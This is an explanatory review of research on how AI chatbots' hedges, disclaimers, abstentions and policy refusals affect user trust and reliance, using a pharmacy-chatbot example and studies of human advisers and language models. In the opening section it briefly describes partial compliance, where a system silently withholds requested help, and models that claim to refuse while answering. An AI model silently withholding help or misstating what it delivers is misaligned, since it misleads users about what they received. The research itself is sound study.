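# How Expressed Limits and Refusals Shape User Trust in AI Systems

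## What are expressed limits, and what does it mean to trust an AI system?

An expressed limit is any statement, by an AI system or about it, that the system may be wrong, does not know something, or cannot or will not do something. Such statements are common in chatbots built on large language models, the programs that write text in reply to a user's question. Some appear inside an answer, some stay on the screen throughout the conversation, and some replace the answer. Researchers in psychology, communication and human-computer interaction study how these statements affect people's trust in the answer, the chatbot and the organisation that offers it.

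### Forms of expressed limit

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website. A customer who takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a sore back. The customer might get any of five replies.

| Form | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| Confident answer | "Avoid it if you can. Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys." |
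| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys." |
| Disclaimer | The confident answer, word for word, above a fixed line: "This assistant can make mistakes." |
| Abstention | "I don't have reliable information on how these two drugs interact, so I can't answer." |
| Policy refusal | "I'm not allowed to advise on combining medicines. Please ask a pharmacist." |

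A hedge is wording that marks a particular answer as uncertain without withholding it. A disclaimer is a standing warning that applies to every answer, whatever the question. An abstention occurs when the system declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or ability to do so reliably. A policy refusal occurs when a rule or safety concern forbids the answer, whether or not the system could give it.

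The chatbot could also describe ibuprofen as a common painkiller without mentioning its interaction with lisinopril. This is partial compliance, in which the system gives general information but withholds the specific help the user wanted and doesn't say so. Partial compliance doesn't express a limit, but it matters here because a company can choose it instead of an open refusal, and the customer may never notice.

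Researchers draw these lines in different places. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the technical literature by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for nearly everything in the lower half of the table, including expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm. It models the decision with three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0, answers if all three are 1, and otherwise abstains partially under a rule the designer picks. The broad term makes sense for engineers, since all three scores feed one decision, but in the study of trust it hides a difference that users may care about. A low confidence score means the chatbot has no reliable answer about the two drugs, while a low score on human values means it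 will not give one, and a customer has little reason to draw the same conclusion from both.

Hedges and abstentions overlap. Under the grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether language models hold back on questions they cannot answer, both "I don't know" and "I am not sure" count as abstentions. For a user, the difference is whether an answer follows.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into four kinds: those that cite a lack of capacity, those that cite the provider's rules, those that cite ethics or law, and those that give no reason. The rule-based and ethics-based kinds are both policy refusals in the sense above, but they place responsibility differently. "I'm not allowed to" attributes the refusal to the company's rules, while "that would be wrong" faults the request, and so the person who made it. The paper classifies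 each response by what it delivers, because models sometimes say they are refusing and then answer anyway, or do the reverse. (Its "partial compliance" is also broader than the category above, and includes any response that completes a recognisable part of the task.) The wording a user sees is therefore imperfect evidence of what happened, and a phrase like "I can't help with that" fits an abstention and a policy refusal equally well.

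### What studies measure

Studies of expressed limits measure at least five outcomes, and a headline about "trust" may be based on any of them. Satisfaction is how pleased the person is with the exchange. Perceived credibility is how believable the person finds a message or its source. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a source, which researchers usually measure by asking people. Reliance is what the person does with an answer, such as adopting, checking or ignoring it. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting or checking wrong ones.

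The pharmacy example shows how easily these can differ. The policy refusal may irritate a customer who still thinks better of the pharmacy for sending drug questions to a pharmacist. Another customer may find the confident warning credible and take the ibuprofen anyway because there is no other painkiller in the house.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that much of the later work builds on, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, lack of time, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of using the system also affect whether people rely on it.

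Evidence from chatbot users is consistent with this, though fairly thin. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent users and found practically no correlation between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they double-checked them (r = .01). Trust did correlate with satisfaction (r = .50). About two-thirds said they check before acting, which suggests a habit more than a reaction to doubt. But the survey measured trust and checking with one self-reported item each, and the sample was largely students in technical fields. Excluding five people who gave the same response to every item also changed the correlation between trust and checking to −.12. The study could easily have missed a weak link between the two.

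Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted teaching staff more than AI systems but relied on AI systems more, because of the social barriers to approaching staff. If this pattern is common, a warning could lower students' trust in an AI system without leading any of them to ask a teacher instead.

Conversation logs also give incomplete evidence of trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users say next but reveal little about users' private beliefs or later decisions.

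Reliance is also different from appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, one user might accept those 80 answers and reject the 20 wrong ones. A second user might also reject 20 answers, but pick them at random, and so reject about 16 right answers and accept about 16 wrong ones. Both users agree with the chatbot 80% of the time, so measuring only agreement would give them the same score.

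Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to capture this difference. The basic measures are over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. In 20 of the studies participants answered a question themselves, then saw the AI system's advice, and could then revise. That design allows two finer measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

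- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, and records how often the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, and records how often the person holds firm.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because that agreement doesn't show that the person exercised judgement. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Their evidence comes mostly from lay participants and crowd workers, often working on tasks outside their expertise, and 7 of the 22 studies used simulated AI advice. All of these measures also require the researcher to know the right answer, which seriously limits their use for personal questions about health or money, where there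 may be no agreed answer.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most useful explanation of why admitting a weakness might do anything other than reduce trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. In this model, trust depends on how the truster perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable, which includes acting in line with what one says.

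Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with an employee choosing a mentor. A skilled and honest manager with no attachment to the employee may be the wrong person to tell about mistakes. A well-meaning manager without skill could damage the employee's career while trying to help.

In the pharmacy example, the abstention counts against the chatbot's ability, since a pharmacy's chatbot ought to have reliable information on common drug interactions. It may also be evidence of integrity, because the customer probably would not have caught a confident guess. Mayer and colleagues' model assigns no weights to these opposing effects, and they leave open how low one factor can fall before trust breaks down. They do propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster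 has had much chance to observe benevolence, so an admission of ignorance might do more for a newcomer's trust than for a regular user's. That is a guess from theory, which cannot by itself predict the net effect.

A change in perceived integrity may also have no effect on behaviour. In the *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) experiment, competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance, and it did so only modestly (p = .04). If the result holds up, an honest admission could lead people to rate a chatbot more favourably but follow its advice less.

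Mayer and colleagues limit their model to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Some users see a chatbot as a party with intentions and others see it as a tool, so the model may not apply to every user. Lee and See avoid this problem by describing trust in automation as based on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose replaces benevolence and refers to the designers' intentions.

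### Trust in the answer, the system and the operator

An expressed limit can change trust in this answer, in the system as a whole, or in the operator, which is the organisation that offers the system to users and makes claims about it. Here the operator is the pharmacy chain. The developer that trained the underlying model may be another company that the customer has never heard of.

There is no reason to expect trust in all of these to rise and fall together. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on its support and fairness. A hedge applies first to the answer that contains it, while a disclaimer is about the system. A policy refusal reveals a rule that somebody made, and the customer may credit or blame the pharmacy for it. Mayer and colleagues describe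 a similar shift among employees, who stop questioning a manager's integrity over an inconsistent decision once they learn that the order came from above. They add that strong organisational control can keep trust from growing, since people may read good conduct as obedience. By the same reasoning, a user who assumes that a company scripted its chatbot's modesty may give the chatbot no credit for it.

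Trust also depends on the task. Mayer and colleagues write that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the qualification "trust them to do what?" Some chatbot users deliberately adjust their trust in this way. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, collected written accounts from 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. One participant described trusting the information completely when an error would be harmless, and 70 to 80% when it had to be correct. A survey item such as Pyae's "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" averages over these differences, so it cannot show whether a hedge made someone doubt a specific answer that warranted doubt.

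### Calibration and the aim of appropriate reliance

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a chatbot says it is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers and about 70 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and calling that "calibrated trust" helps avoid confusion. A chatbot can be well calibrated even if its users ignore the confidence it states.

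Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it leads to disuse, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

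A user who places the same moderately high trust in every answer from an 80%-accurate chatbot has about the right level of trust overall, but still cannot tell which fifth of the answers are wrong. Lee and See therefore also consider resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A disclaimer under every answer can lower overall trust, but it does not help the user tell which answers are wrong. A hedge can help with this if it is an informative limit, meaning that it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

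Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", and recent work on chatbots has adopted the same aim. By that standard, lower trust is not a success in itself either. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found that structured information about risks reduced people's trust in language models for health questions without making them more confident about when to rely on one. That drop may be an improvement for people who had trusted the models too much, but it is a loss for people whose trust was already about right, and the average rating cannot distinguish the two.

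## When does a person gain or lose credibility by admitting a limit?

Much of what researchers know about expressed limits comes from experiments on human advisers, such as court witnesses, financial advisers, sports forecasters and scientists. In some experiments listeners prefer the adviser who sounds sure, while in others they prefer one who admits doubt or concedes a weakness. These results may differ because the experiments varied in what listeners knew about the adviser's record, what the doubt was about, and what the adviser stood to lose by voicing it.

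### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

When listeners know little else about two advisers, they tend to favour the more confident one. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. Both advisers estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise.

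*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes two financial advisers who always predicted the same direction for each stock, and so were both right about the same 18 of 24 stocks. One was overconfident and added 15 percentage points, so that a 65% chance of a rise became 80%. Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct predictions students thought each had made.

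The students saw how the stocks performed, so ignorance of the results cannot explain their preference. Sah and colleagues suggest that the overconfident adviser may have looked better one stock at a time. On the 18 stocks that both advisers called correctly, the bolder estimate was closer to the outcome. The harm from overconfidence shows only in the average error. If a stock has a 65% chance of rising, and each forecast is scored by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall), a 65% forecast has an expected error of 0.2275 and an 80% forecast has an expected error of 0.25. A listener who only counts how often each forecast came close will not notice the difference. The students also had no money at stake, so they had little reason to work it out.

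Relying on confidence can be reasonable. Outside the laboratory, confident people are often more accurate, although the link can be weak. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) adds a social explanation that treats confidence as a commitment. Speakers who claim to be certain risk more blame if they are wrong, so they should do so mainly when they have good evidence. On this account, a listener has some reason to believe a confident stranger, but only if mistakes come to light and have consequences for the stranger.

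### When listeners discover a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how a visible mistake affects a confident speaker's credibility. Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either certain or uncertain, and either correctly stated when a campus thief left the victim's room or placed it an hour and a half too early. Students found the certain witness more credible when the time was correct, but the uncertain witness more credible when it was wrong. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that a prosecution witness who erred after admitting uncertainty was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a certain witness who made no error.

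In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one. Participants found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Then they favoured the unconfident witness. Because the mistake was not about the accident, participants seem to have used it to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence in general. Adults make this inference, but young children apparently do not. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports experiments in which children aged 5 and 6 considered a speaker's confidence and accuracy, but not how well the two matched.

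Sah and colleagues added prize money and measured behaviour as well as opinion. They asked 184 people, nearly all of them students, to guess the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, participants saw an estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could then revise their own. Each adviser stated either 95% or 30% confidence on average, and was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all of them. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five.

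Among accurate advisers, the confident ones earned slightly higher credibility ratings than the unconfident ones (4.00 against 3.67). Among inaccurate advisers, confidence lowered the rating from 2.84 to 2.23. Confidence had no reliable effect on how far participants moved from their own guess towards the adviser's estimate, which was 84% of the way for accurate advisers and 54% for inaccurate ones.

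A follow-up with 377 people varied how easily they could check the adviser. In the group that received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, the results were largely the same as before. People who received no feedback moved their answers 93% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 60% of the way towards that of unconfident ones. A third group could buy feedback on each photograph with one of the lottery tickets they were earning. They followed confident advisers more (77% against 54%) but did not rate them as significantly more credible, so credibility ratings alone would not have shown the influence of confidence in this group.

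For anyone designing a warning, the most important result is how often participants bought feedback. They did so about 22% of the times they could. Over five rounds, those with an unconfident adviser bought it an average of 1.58 times, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident adviser. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often they bought it. An adviser's doubt therefore prompted more checking than confidence did, so people whose adviser was confident but wrong were among the least likely to discover the error.

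Confident speakers don't always lose credibility when they are wrong, because listeners also consider whether the confidence was reasonable. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued in 2008 that credibility depends on whether people had good grounds for what they believed. *Speaker trustworthiness* repeated one of their experiments online and added the opposite case, in which a confident witness is right by luck. Participants read two witnesses' accounts of a car accident. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, one with confidence and the other without. Participants rated each witness from 1 (not credible) to 6 (credible), and again after each new piece of information.

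| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unconfident witness |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (108 people)** | | |
| Testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both identified the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| The real passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| **Second experiment (109 people)** | | |
| Testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Both identified the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

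The confident witness's rating ranged from 2.67 to 4.79, while the unconfident witness's stayed between 3.79 and 4.10. Admitting doubt lowered the witness's credibility somewhat at the start but protected it almost completely afterwards. It also carried no penalty when the witness turned out to be right. In Sah and colleagues' first study, accurate but unconfident advisers lost a little credibility, but in the free-feedback group of the second study, the difference was too small to be reliable.

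The experiments tested this protection only for a witness who hedged selectively. The "unconfident" witness was sure about the accident and the weather, and unsure only about the passenger. A witness who expressed the same doubt about all of the testimony might have fared worse.

### Uncertain advice and unconfident advisers

People can express uncertainty about their own knowledge ("I'm not sure the Cubs will win") or about the event itself ("the Cubs have a 57% chance of winning"). Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of basketball or baseball games and could earn money for being right. They received good advice, based on betting markets and worded in different ways.

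Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes some advisers who began with "I am not sure, but I think" and others who simply made their prediction. Separately, the researchers varied the form of the advice, which could be a flat prediction, a percentage, a range of scores or a statement that one team was more likely to win. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

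Participants gave clearly lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, but they generally did not rate advice lower for expressing uncertainty. They rated percentages, such as 57%, more highly than unqualified predictions, and they did not penalize ranges. When making their own predictions, they were as likely to follow uncertain advice as certain advice. However, they rated "will probably win" below "will win".

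Two further studies asked people to choose between advisers. The economics blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes the result for a choice between a flat prediction and an approximate percentage: 82.4% of participants chose the second adviser when that adviser gave the percentage, compared with 16.2% when that adviser gave the flat prediction. According to INSEAD Knowledge, people preferred more informative probabilities, such as 73% or 85%, to figures close to 50%.

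A flat prediction about a baseball game is hard to believe because everyone knows that weaker teams sometimes win. An adviser who gives a percentage can admit that the result is uncertain and still sound like an expert. Listeners may be less tolerant of uncertainty when they think the adviser ought to know the answer, which limits what the studies show. *Speaker trustworthiness* cites work by Kominsky and colleagues in which people believed a confident speaker more when the information was knowable. When nobody could know the answer, people took admitting ignorance as a sign of expertise, which Kominsky and colleagues call "virtuous ignorance".

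Listeners also differ in how they judge confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Thinking style had no effect when the situation itself was highly certain.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, directly measured whether people follow an adviser, which is different from whether they like one. Across 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a numerical prediction, usually about a sports game, and then saw an adviser's best guess. For at least half of them, the guess came with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. For example, an adviser might predict that two football teams would most likely score 45 points in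 total, with a 75% chance of scoring between 30 and 60.

The interval made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. In the studies that measured choices about sports, participants chose the adviser's guess over their own about 3 percentage points more often when it had an interval. The difference was in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. An adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may seem less believable, and people whose own guess lies outside the interval may take that as a sign they are wrong.

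The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice. In some conditions the researchers replaced the good forecasts with random ones, and intervals raised reliance on the random forecasts no less than on the good ones. A range around a number can therefore raise reliance without making it more appropriate. However, a shift of 3 points will rarely do much harm or good in a single decision.

Numbers also seem safer than words for expressing uncertainty when an organisation reports a fact. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, on statistics such as unemployment and migration figures. Readers noticed when a report included uncertainty, but a numerical range did little or no damage to their trust in the figure or its source. A verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust slightly. The poor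 result for "probably" among sports fans fits this pattern. This may be because a range suggests that somebody has measured the uncertainty, while a vague phrase leaves readers to guess its size.

### Doubt from recognised experts

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) reported that expressing doubt can make an expert more persuasive. Their participants read restaurant reviews by a professional critic or an amateur, who sounded either certain or uncertain. The critic was more persuasive when sounding uncertain, and the amateur when sounding certain. In their explanation, a hesitant expert surprises people, so they pay more attention to the review, which makes it more persuasive if its arguments are good.

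In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2010), Tormala offers a reason why earlier studies had found something different. Witnesses and stock advisers deal with questions that have a correct answer, so listeners may treat certainty as evidence of being right. In matters of taste there is less to be right about, and certainty can have other effects.

A later replication of their second experiment, with 1,018 participants, found no sign that doubt helped experts. Certainty made the expert's review more persuasive (d = 0.28, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations and 0.2 is conventionally small). It had a smaller positive effect for the amateur, which could have been chance. Both studies used the same kind of restaurant recommendation, so a difference between facts and tastes cannot explain why the results differed. The new result gives more support to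 the plain confidence heuristic.

Experts can still gain trust by being seen as humble. Koetke and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,034 participants on intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. The first found that people who saw scientists as more humble also trusted them more. In the next three, participants read about a scientist described as either high or low in intellectual humility. They found the humble scientist more trustworthy and believed that scientist's research more. In one of these studies, they were also more willing to follow the scientist's recommendations. The scientist's gender and ethnicity did not change the effect.

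These experiments and the restaurant studies tested different things. In the three central studies, participants were told that a scientist was open to being wrong, and the comparison was with someone described as lacking humility, who may simply have seemed arrogant. A scientist who says "I'm not sure about this result" shows character but also raises a question about the result. Koetke and colleagues' fifth study tested ways for scientists to convey humility themselves, but which of these work best is less settled. In terms of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, a description of a scientist as humble can raise perceived integrity and benevolence without lowering perceived ability, while a hedge on a specific finding may raise the first two but also lower perceived ability.

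### Conceding a weakness

Listeners also consider why a person is admitting something. If self-interest can't explain the admission, they are more likely to think it is honest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) demonstrated this by having participants read an argument about the power of the courts, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little effect when arguing for weaker courts, which would have suited a criminal, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing for stronger ones.

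An adviser who admits a limit can be in a similar position. Sah and colleagues note that many professional advisers earn money when people take their advice, whether or not it is accurate. For them, telling a client to ask somebody else means losing a sale. Disclosing a conflict of interest is a different kind of admission, since it gives the listener a reason to doubt the adviser's motives.

Advertisers deliberately use the same principle in two-sided messages, which include some negative information along with the positive. For example, a paint company might admit that its range of colours is small and then say that the paint lasts for twenty years. In a meta-analysis of experiments on such advertisements, Eisend (2006) found that the concession made the source more credible on average. How much more persuasive it made the advertisement depended on factors such as how much negative information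 the advertisement contained and how important the weakness was to buyers.

The importance of the admitted weakness matters because the admission gives buyers evidence about the product as well as the seller. Someone who wants white paint won't mind that the paint comes in few colours, and may believe the claim about durability more readily after the company admits it. If the company admitted that the paint sometimes peels, buyers might admire its honesty but buy another brand. The advertiser also chooses which weakness to mention, so a harmless admission can raise credibility without telling buyers much about how honest the rest of the advertisement is. Formal models of credibility examine that problem.

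### Which conditions hold for an AI model?

Several of the conditions that let people gain credibility by admitting a limit are weaker or absent for an AI model. The clearest example is having something to lose. A witness who is confidently wrong loses standing, and a financial adviser who turns away business loses income, so the witness's confidence is some evidence of knowledge and the adviser's refusal is some evidence of honesty. An AI model has no career, and users see no reputation of its own that it could lose. The operator does have a reputation, but a cautious statement may protect the operator from complaints, so it is weak evidence of honesty. A model's confident wording is likewise weak evidence of knowledge, although users may still trust it out of habit.

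Users can check some answers more easily than others. A programmer who runs a piece of code soon finds out whether it works, much like the participants who received free feedback. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together is closer to the participants who had to pay for feedback, because checking takes a phone call or a search, and a fluent answer gives them little reason to bother. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that a hedge could help by prompting that check. Regular users have one advantage over jurors, which is that they see hundreds of answers from the same system. But they learn only about the errors that surface, and a system's record on recipes may be a poor guide to its accuracy on medicines.

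An AI model can express doubt about the world or about its own knowledge, and users can't tell which from "I'm not sure" alone. "Forecasters put the chance of rain at 60%" is the kind of uncertain advice that Gaertig and Simmons found people accept. In the pharmacy example, "I'm not sure, but I think ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril" expresses doubt about something that pharmacists know and reference works contain. If users judge chatbots as they judge people, they will blame that doubt on the chatbot rather than on gaps in medical knowledge.

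Koetke and colleagues' humble scientists also had a recognised profession, so their humility added to expertise that readers could already assume. A chatbot answers questions on every subject and has no comparable credential in most of them. Some users will assume it is an expert and could see an admitted limit as modesty, while others will assume it is not and could see the same admission as confirmation.

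The hardest condition to meet may be that the admitted weakness is unimportant. People use a question-answering system to get correct answers, so "I can make mistakes" admits a weakness in the accuracy they came for. A narrower admission, such as "I can't see your prescription record", is more like the paint company admitting that it has a small range of colours. It doesn't cast doubt on the general information about the medicines, and the customer knows what to take to a pharmacist.

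However, some benefits of admitting a limit don't depend on the adviser having a personal stake. In 10 of Gaertig and Simmons's 12 studies on confidence intervals, the adviser was a statistical model. People still followed its forecasts slightly more when they came with a range. A range is useful whoever supplies it, because people can compare it with their own estimate. But these forecasts were of scores and counts, for which a range is easy to state and understand, and many questions people ask a chatbot have no numerical answer.

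## What happens when an AI model says it is not sure?

In most experiments, hedging by an AI model makes people less confident in its answer. This can help them make better decisions, even when researchers add the hedges at random. How much it helps depends on the wording, how often the system is wrong, and whether people can check the answer elsewhere.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most people would not know the answers or find them directly with a quick search. Participants could use any source, including the web.

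Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A", while the fourth had no AI system. The answers were taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four were right and four were wrong. One group saw them without hedges. In another, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

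| Outcome | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Same final answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Right final answer | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Right when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
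| Right when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no hedges. The last two rows come from an exploratory analysis.

First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system's answers, less keen to use it and less likely to agree with it, but also more accurate. The trust ratings alone would have made the hedges look like a failure.

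Participants also rated the system's trustworthiness, including its ability, benevolence and integrity, and the average was close to 4 out of 5 in all three groups. Because that rating combines six statements, a rise in perceived integrity could have offset a fall in perceived ability.

The gain in accuracy came from the questions that the system got wrong. But the hedges made up for only part of the harm that the AI system did, because people with no AI system did much better still on those questions. Of the people with no AI system, 93% said they had searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged AI answers.

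When a system is wrong half the time, almost any extra doubt is useful. Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, which gives some idea of how hedging would affect users of a better system. An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the system was wrong (from 33% to 48%) and lowered it by about 12 when the system was right (from 95% to 83%). On those figures, a hedge raises accuracy on average only if the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. If the system were right 80% of the time and hedged at random, each hedge would lower accuracy by about 6 points on average. This is only a rough guide, because people might react differently to a system they knew to be good.

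The wording also affected what participants blamed for the doubt. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the AI system's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% versus 41%). Gaertig and Simmons found a similar difference between advice from people who are unsure of themselves and advice about uncertain events.

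Only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. The first-person group also caught more errors in answers that carried no hedge. They got 44% of those questions right, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges. First-person hedges seem to lower trust in the system as well as in the hedged answer, while impersonal hedges seem to affect only the answer. A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid liability or to appear thoughtful.

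### What models know and what users think they know

Language models produce some information about how likely they are to be right. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the probability of the chosen option tends to be higher when the answer is right. Users normally see only the text of the answer, not these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

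In the first of two main experiments, participants read a question and a model's ordinary explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Steyvers and colleagues looked at two gaps between the models' confidence and the participants'. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each one's confidence matches the actual accuracy of the answers, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

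Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The probabilities the models assigned ranked the right answer higher about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78% of the time for GPT-4o. Participants' estimates did so only 59 to 60% of the time.

The calibration gap was also large, and UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, said in announcing the study that people generally overestimate these models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Participants who expected the models to be as accurate as an everyday chatbot would have guessed too high for that reason alone. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this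 way because it does not depend on the average level of confidence.

In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but participants who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words, while a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine.

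Prompting a model to sound unsure can also introduce an error into a correct answer. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people in a simulated trivia task relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of those with "I'm completely sure it's". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants still agreed with 73% of the answers that opened with a first-person hedge. One possible reason is that the full explanation and links that followed the hedge cancelled much of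 the doubt.

### When moderate doubt earns the most trust

These results suggest that people trust a model less the more doubt it expresses. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), however, trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when the model expressed medium uncertainty, whether or not it was accurate. The study had 156 people play Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue and a teammate works out which words on the table it refers to. An AI model helped them and expressed low, medium or high uncertainty about its suggestions.

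The model that expressed the least doubt did not earn the most trust, so hedging does not always reduce trust. The game used, Codenames, may explain part of this result. Nobody can be certain what a Codenames clue refers to, so a flat claim to know sounds implausible, as it does in a baseball forecast but not in an answer to a medical question.

The experiments also measured different things. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a particular answer was right, and a person can lower that estimate while thinking better of the system. Kim and colleagues measured trust in the system, but they compared strong hedges with none. They had no condition with something like "I'm fairly sure", so they could not have found a peak in trust at moderate uncertainty.

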